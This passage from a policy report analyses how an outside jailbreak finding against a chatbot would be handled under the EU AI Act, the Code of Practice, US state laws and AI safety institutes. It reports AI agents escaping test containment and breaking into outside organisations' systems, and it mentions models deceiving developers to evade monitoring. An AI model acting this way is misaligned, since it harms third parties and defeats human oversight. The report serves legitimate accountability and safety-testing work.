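The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to its model, or fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested. The university team's finding is most relevant to the first and last grounds. The other two concern how the developer treats the Commission, so the Commission will usually have the evidence already. It could therefore fine a developer for obstructing an investigation even if the finding that prompted the investigation was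 wrong.

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can request information and test the model beforehand. It can also act quickly in an emergency. The 2026 regulation allows it to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. It needs two things for this:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
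- a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act

An outside finding can help show urgency, but it is less likely to show an infringement. If government biologists confirmed that one of the 12 answers was a complete protocol that a novice could follow, that would be a strong argument for urgency. If the developer then admitted, in reply to an information request, that it had never tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons, the Commission would also have a prima facie infringement.

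Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The developer can ask for more time, which it might need to re-run hundreds of prompts and have its own biologists read the answers.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. The university team should therefore keep its logs and its sealed file for much longer than the 90 days it plans to wait before publishing its summary.

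If the Commission closes a case without a fine, a later outside finding could help reopen it. The 2026 regulation allows a case to be reopened if the developer has broken its binding promises, the decision to close the case relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### What the developer can see

Once the developer has received the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file, which could include the university team's report. Under Article 9 of the Commission's 2026 regulation, people who volunteer documents for the proceedings agree that the developer's side may get access to them.

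The Commission gives the developer every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A small number of lawyers, economists and technical experts who work for the developer but aren't its employees can normally see the whole file unredacted. They must sign terms that let them use the material only for the case and related proceedings, and share it only with others who have signed the same terms.

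This openness is justified because a developer can't properly answer an accusation based on prompts and transcripts it hasn't seen, and a fine based on secret evidence would be vulnerable in court. The team may not mind the developer seeing its prompts, since the developer needs them to fix the flaw. The team should worry more about the biological answers reaching more people, and about any document that identifies an employee who helped the team.

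In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers and experts. It decides by weighing the harm that disclosure would cause "the party that submitted the documents" against the developer's right to defend itself. That test suits trade secrets better than instructions for making a weapon, because disclosing those instructions would mostly harm other people. The Commission can also let the lawyers and experts read documents only at its premises, which may be a better safeguard for the biological material.

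The team should mark the confidential parts of its report clearly and prepare a redacted version before it sends anything. If the Commission asks for these and the team doesn't provide them, the Commission may treat the whole report as non-confidential. If the Commission disagrees with the team about what is confidential, the team has one week to object before disclosure.

The Commission is preparing similar rules for cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk and Andrš, November 2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to files but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The same concern applies to researchers who report a model, particularly if they depend on the developer for their accounts.

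### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first enforcement cases began with the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The AI Office did not have to establish whether these events were possible, because both companies had said they happened.

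Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

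The scientific panel contributed questions about the escapes. The Commission asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter summarises an open letter in which three campaign and research groups urged EU leaders to use their full powers if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

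On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report from the same day, published in Greek as *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026). Proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

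The companies may argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The developer in the invented case would find that argument much harder to make, because the university team tested a chatbot that was already on sale. But the team would still have to persuade the AI Office that the chatbot's 12 answers were dangerous, while nobody disputes that the agents broke into real companies' systems.

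## What the EU Code of Practice asks developers to do with outside findings

If the university team had sent its report only to the developer, or had just posted a summary on its website, a developer that had signed the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter would still have to deal with it. Signatories promise to look for information about their models' risks, including from outsiders, and to tell the AI Office when it undermines their case that those risks are acceptable. The AI Office might therefore learn of the finding from the developer.

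The Code is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores part of it must show in another way that it meets its duties under Article 55.

### Where signatories have to look

The measures in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* follow the order of a risk assessment. Under Measure 2.1, a developer lists the systemic risks its model might pose. It must consider relevant information about the model and similar models, which can include a finding about a competitor's chatbot, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to it. The university team's report would add little at this stage, because every signatory must examine biological weapons anyway, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An outside finding could add more if it revealed a risk that isn't on that fixed list, such as a threat to public mental health.

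Measure 3.1 covers information that isn't tied to one model. The suggested methods for gathering it include web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and reviews of incident databases. If the team published a paper about a type of attack that works on many chatbots, a competent literature review should find it. The developer must then use what it learns to design its own tests. Those tests must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and a developer that kept testing with weaker attacks than the published one would struggle to meet that standard.

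The provision most directly relevant to a jailbreak is in Appendix 3. It requires a developer whose case depends on its safeguards to consider how far anyone has already bypassed them. The 12 answers are evidence of such a bypass.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model after its release. It lists 11 example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, public leaderboards and support for independent researchers. Signatories must take the examples into account but don't have to use them all, so a developer without a bug bounty may still comply. A developer that sells its own chatbot must also monitor the model in the chatbot, and might notice the team's 400 attempts before the team writes to it.

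Measure 9.1 concerns serious incidents. Signatories promise to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Such a review should find events like the Gujarat ricin case. A controlled test described in a paper is not that kind of event, because nobody was hurt. But if a developer's staff read the paper while looking for incidents, the developer can hardly claim it was unaware of the flaw.

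### When a finding requires an update

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends the AI Office a "Model Report". The report explains why the developer considers the systemic risks acceptable, and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6 the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include:

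- one of the conditions the developer named has come true
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate

None of the examples mentions jailbreaks, so whether the finding undermines the developer's explanation depends largely on what the developer originally wrote. If it told the AI Office that its safeguards fail in at most 0.1 per cent of determined attempts, it should expect at most 0.4 successes in 400 independent attempts, and the chance of 12 or more is far below one in a billion. If the biologist graded the answers correctly, either the safeguards are weaker than the developer believed or the team used better attacks than the developer did, and both would undermine the explanation. But if the developer had assumed a failure rate of 2 per cent, 400 attempts would produce 12 or more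 successes about 11 per cent of the time, so the count alone would be only weak evidence against the explanation.

Other developers might argue that their model doesn't know enough to help anyone build a weapon, whether or not it refuses. The success rate is then almost irrelevant, but the best of the 12 answers could prove the developer wrong.

| What the developer learns | Update needed? | Reason |
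|---|---|---|
| The 12 answers are vague, and its report had assumed a failure rate of 2 per cent | Probably not | The finding is consistent with the report |
| One approach works 60 per cent of the time, and its own tests missed it | Yes | Those tests overstated the strength of the safeguards |
| One answer is a complete protocol, which its report said the model could not produce | Yes | The report was wrong about what the model can do |
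| Police stop someone who was using such answers to prepare an attack | Yes | This is a near miss |
| The attack works on a competitor's similar model but fails in a thorough test of its own | Probably not | Its own safeguards held |
| The attack worked, but a patch now blocks it | Perhaps | Tests that missed this attack may have missed others |

An update must reflect a full new risk assessment, and if the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. These obligations give developers a reason to decide that a finding is immaterial. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have stayed the same. The AI Office may therefore not learn of a newly discovered weakness in an old model unless the developer decides that the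 weakness is material.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises this kind of discretion. She argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies well to Measure 7.6, although signatories promise to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show them to the AI Office on request. The Office could ask when the developer learned of the team's finding, who assessed it, and why they thought it immaterial. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026.

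### Evaluators the developer chooses

The Code gives a much more definite role to outsiders whom the developer has selected. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment, which signatories carry out at least before release. This requirement doesn't apply to models that count as "similarly safe", or to developers that searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

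In return they get far more access than the university team, which had ordinary accounts and didn't know which filters were in place. Depending on the test, they may use a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and read its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Measure 3.5 adds another group of evaluators after release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the least protected version. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The university team could therefore apply, but the developer would decide whether to accept it.

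The selected evaluators' work is also more likely to reach the regulator. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from evaluators who took part under Appendix 3.5, as far as confidentiality allows, and the developer must explain why it chose those evaluators. The measure does not cover reports from uninvited testers, so the developer could leave the university team's report out of the first Model Report and mention it later only if it led to an update.

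The AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and published its account of the workshop in October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office thinks evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

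The workshop invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), describes the planned requirements as mainly for evaluators whom developers engage. The university team doesn't need a good score before it can send in a finding. If the AI Office applied the criteria informally, the team would probably do well on independence and biology but might have little experience of testing models. Rejecting the finding for that reason would be a mistake, because the prompts and answers can be checked whatever the team's qualifications.

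### The promise not to retaliate

Measure 3.5 also contains a promise that resembles the safe harbours described earlier. Signatories will not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly permits it
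2. do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows
3. do not deliberately use their access to do anything that could seriously endanger public safety or security
4. do not threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain with what they have found
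5. follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

The procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. The developer can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. That exception could reasonably cover the team's prompts and the 12 answers, but it would be harder to apply to a summary containing the success rate and the grading method.

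The promise may not protect uninvited testers. It refers to "the independent external evaluators" directly after two paragraphs about people to whom the developer has given access, and the third condition mentions "their access", so it seems more natural to read the promise as covering only those people. There is some support for a broader reading. The university team fits the Code's definition of "independent external", which requires only that a person be free of the developer's control and not depend on it financially or otherwise. The Code also tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, and punishing people who report dangerous flaws would frustrate that purpose. But a researcher deciding whether to risk an account ban shouldn't rely on the broader reading.

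Even under the broader reading, the team might have trouble with the fourth condition. Announcing a publication date does not count as a threat if it follows "pre-agreed policies and timelines", but the team set its 90-day timeline alone. Its safest course would be to follow the developer's published procedure, which in most cases has to allow publication in less than 90 days. The AI Office could remove much of the doubt by saying publicly that it expects signatories to treat uninvited testers the same way if those testers meet the five conditions.

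### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model for a particular systemic risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

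The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

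This saves effort when a company releases a slightly smaller version of an existing model. But the benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how easily someone can jailbreak it. A new model with the same scores but weaker refusals could qualify for the exemption if the developer hadn't noticed the difference. Because the exemption also means the developer no longer has to give outsiders free access after release, uninvited testers may be the most likely to find the weakness.

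An outside finding can end the exemption. If the university team's report gave the developer reasonable grounds to think the March model's risks were unacceptable, the developer could no longer use that model as a reference. It would have six months to find another reference for any model that relied on the March model, or to do all the work it had skipped. One jailbreak could therefore affect several products, including some the team never tested.

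### Objections to the drafts

The Code went through three drafts, and its outside-testing requirements were controversial. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office and others before release, and that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits.

Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register argue the developers' side, though neither names its author. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected to giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access on request. It preferred external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* wanted external assessment to be optional. It pointed out that Recital 114 of the Act lets developers choose internal or external testing, that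 there are few expert assessors, and that the criteria for a valid external test are still being developed. It also asked for near-miss reporting to be removed, which it said went beyond the Act.

Twelve digital-industry associations complained in an open letter that the third draft's reporting obligations were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Google's German subsidiary was milder, saying in its register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), that it wanted obligations that companies could implement and that were consistent with the Act.

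The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, lobbied in the other direction, for mandatory testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to its register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025). Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, made the basic case for third-party testing in a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. When "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", she said, the results can be biased and hard to apply elsewhere.

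The final Code requires external evaluation, with the two exceptions described above. It doesn't require a separate report for each near miss, but a near miss can trigger an update to the Model Report. This seems fair. A shortage of assessors should excuse a developer only if it has searched and found none. And developers that would rather rely on external research and bug bounties than on formal evaluators can't easily dismiss a finding because it came from outside a formal evaluation.

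The debate has since moved on to evaluators who work inside the companies. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks all leading developers to take in evaluators who keep full editorial control and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. The AI Office plans a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Its invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants*, describes "employee-like access" to internal models, staff and documents, and asks on what grounds a developer might delay publication. Evaluators with this access could check what a company had done with reports from people like the university team.

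### Who has signed

By April 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI, which makes Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to outside findings. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the chapter probably doesn't apply to them. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have models with systemic risk.

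Neither Meta nor Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models that Mindgard jailbroke, was on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that hasn't signed can show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. If its model has systemic risk, it still has to test the model and reduce the risks under Article 55. But it has not promised to search research papers for signs of incidents, to update a Model Report, or to leave evaluators' accounts alone. If Moonshot had ignored Mindgard's emails altogether, the AI Office would have had to argue from the general wording of Article 55 that Moonshot should have answered them.

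## What voluntary commitments and US state laws say about outside findings

The university team may also want to report its finding in the United States, where many leading developers are based. Congress has passed nothing like the AI Act, so the rules come from voluntary commitments and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. This section compares whether they require a company to accept an outsider's report, answer it, pass it to an authority, or change anything because of it. None of the three state laws requires an answer, and companies will rarely have to tell an authority about a finding that has harmed nobody.

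### Promises made in Washington, Seoul and Paris

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made several commitments at the White House. One was to encourage "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" through bounties, contests or prizes. This required the companies to accept reports, at least from people who followed their rules, but not to answer them or tell the government about them. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market.

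The companies kept the promise in a narrow sense. The 2024 bounties described earlier mostly protected people looking for traditional security flaws. Three of the companies that made the commitments (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) had suspended researchers' accounts, though some of those suspensions may have come before the promise.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies repeated the promise about third-party reporting in almost the same words. They also agreed to publish frameworks on how they would assess and limit severe risks, and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The frameworks have mattered more than the reporting promise because states later made them binding. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers' reporting was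 "consistent and sufficient".

In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls the president's plan a "self-regulatory safety framework". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. Auditors hired by a company also have no obvious reason to read a report from researchers the company did not invite. The standards could give them a reason by including a review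 of the outside findings a company has received and what it did about them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A signatory could therefore refuse every outside test on the grounds that none was appropriate. The call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

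### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Suppose the developer in the invented case is one of them.

Any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office "shall" review the reports that developers send but only "may" review the public's. Someone who makes a report has to give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The team would struggle with the reasons, because the law recognises only four kinds of incident:

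- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One way is by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The 12 answers might be evidence of such a risk, but nobody has been harmed. Only the deception category requires no harm, and it concerns models that deceive their developers, whereas the team's test involved people deceiving the model.

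The law excludes behaviour that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but only from the deception category. The other categories don't need this exclusion in practice, because a controlled test rarely injures anyone. The exclusion also covers only behaviour the test was designed to elicit, so if outsiders testing a model's knowledge of biology caught it disabling its developer's monitoring, the developer might have to report it.

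SB 53 also includes a version of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a library book that contains the same instructions, but not to another company's poorly protected chatbot. This prevents two developers with weak safeguards from each citing the other's model as an excuse.

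California's law counts a break-in at another company as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm on the scale the law describes, leads to death or injury, or involves deceiving the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the law did not require OpenAI to disclose it, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That change would probably have covered the break-in, but not the university team's 12 answers.

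The team could still send the office a report, though the office might not read it. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, but a report about anything else might not be exempt. The team should therefore leave out its prompts and the chatbot's answers.

### New York, Illinois and the audits of 2028

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 and has the same exclusion for evaluations. So does SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In both states, the public can report an incident, and officials can choose whether to review the report.

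| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Must a company accept outside reports? | It must publish a way for people to contact it | Same | Same |
| Must it answer them? | No | No | No |
| Must it pass them to an authority? | Only critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Only critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Only critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
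| Must it change anything? | Only if its own framework requires it | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A well-documented email from an outsider could provide enough information to start the 72 hours, even if the developer has not finished its own investigation.

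An earlier New York bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A jailbreak would have been direct evidence of whether a developer had broken the law. The final Act gives outside findings a smaller role because it mostly requires companies to describe their own precautions and follow them. However, it allows the state office that runs it to consider more reporting requirements, so New York could still ask developers to log outside findings and how they responded to them.

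The California Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law has none. New York also dropped audits during drafting, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law that covers frameworks, published risk assessments and public statements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted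 copy of the report.

The auditor doesn't have to test the model or consider what outsiders have found. An outside finding becomes relevant if it casts doubt on whether the developer has kept a promise in its framework. For example, if the developer had promised to re-test its safeguards after any credible jailbreak, the auditor could ask what it did after receiving the university team's report. If the framework contained no such promise, the auditor could approve the company's compliance without reading the report.

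Illinois will also let developers comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The standard must require independent audits. The audits promised under the White House accord could therefore replace the Illinois ones only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document required them and they were at least as strict.

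### Complaints that a company broke its own framework

All three laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An outsider can therefore make a case against a developer by comparing what it wrote with what it did, without testing a model. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has done this twice with OpenAI.

Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said its proxy tests suggested the model could not, but that it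 had no definitive way to measure such independence. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The second complaint, in September, is simpler and concerns missing risk tiers. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires. It said there that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign the model one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI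 said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

The second complaint looks stronger because it depends much less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI could say that it had assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, including the results, by the time it releases a model. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own rule. An adversarial test could help to determine separately whether that made any model more dangerous.

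Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that companies choose the rules themselves. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove specific promises from a framework. The university team could disprove a claim that safeguards will stop 99 per cent of determined attempts, but it is almost impossible for a company to break a promise to apply "appropriate mitigations". Regulators should therefore be wary of treating a lack of complaints about a framework as a sign that the company is safe.

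California also depends on outsiders to notice when a company breaks its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR before OpenAI dismissed him. An employee who could confirm the university team's finding would therefore be safer telling the attorney general than the team.

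### How a broken promise becomes a legal matter

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

An outside finding can change what a developer can reasonably claim. Before the team's report arrived, the developer might honestly have said that its chatbot never helps with biological weapons. If it repeated that claim after confirming the 12 answers, it would have a much harder time arguing good faith. The ban could also apply to a false denial in a press release, because it isn't limited to replies to a regulator. An EU fine for misleading the Commission would not cover such a denial.

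The penalty is small, though. In the earlier example, a false denial saved the developer €2 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter that denial even if exposure were certain, unless the company also feared for its reputation or the attorney general counted several statements as separate violations. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of that revenue. The team could not sue over the statement under SB 53, since only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

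Older consumer laws can apply to companies and promises that the new state laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and many states have similar laws. In a deception case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company can break the law by making a false promise about safety even if it had no duty to promise anything. Vague boasts usually don't break the law, because nobody can show that they are false. Duball wrote in October 2026 that the FTC was reportedly about to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

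State attorneys general have already questioned OpenAI's assurances. In August 2026, several of them, including Iowa's, wrote to the company about the Hugging Face break-in and said it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their evidence included news reports. California opened a formal investigation and demanded information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

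In November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls it a "public nuisance". Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms or endangers a community, and the state can bring it without showing a breach of SB 53.

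Like the EU's inquiries, the California investigation began with a break-in that OpenAI itself had disclosed. A case built on the university team's report would be harder, partly because the state would have to show that the developer's assurances were specific enough to be false. But the report could help prove what the developer knew, much as the New York Times' warnings to OpenAI did in the copyright case. The team should keep proof of when it sent the report, and a copy of the developer's public statements about its safeguards at the time.

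## How AI safety institutes repeat and extend outside tests

Most authorities that might receive the university team's report would struggle to repeat the test themselves. A government laboratory could do it for them, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Either could confirm the weakness, but neither can fine the model's developer or order a fix.

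### What an institute can add

The university team couldn't tell whether the model itself or a filter around it had stopped 388 of the team's attempts. An institute may be able to find out, because developers sometimes give it versions the public can't use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, includes tests of three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, although the models could still refuse requests themselves.

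Institutes can also call on specialists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Government weapons experts could read the 12 answers, which the team can't safely show to many people. CAISI has software that searches for attacks tailored to each model, so it could repeat the team's original prompts and also look for variations on the team's approach.

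Developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen, so secret questions are valuable too. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), whose tests included some non-public ones, put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Secrecy may not explain the whole gap, since DeepSeek chose which results to report while CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. But outside scientists can't check a secret test for mistakes.

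One government test, CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions, measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are accurate. An institute that ran only this kind of test on the university team's chatbot could confirm that its safeguards fail, but it would not learn the most important thing, whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

### Mandates, and how to reach them

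The British government set up AISI in November 2023 to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", as AISI puts it. It tests models before and after release and shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. In its first two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems.

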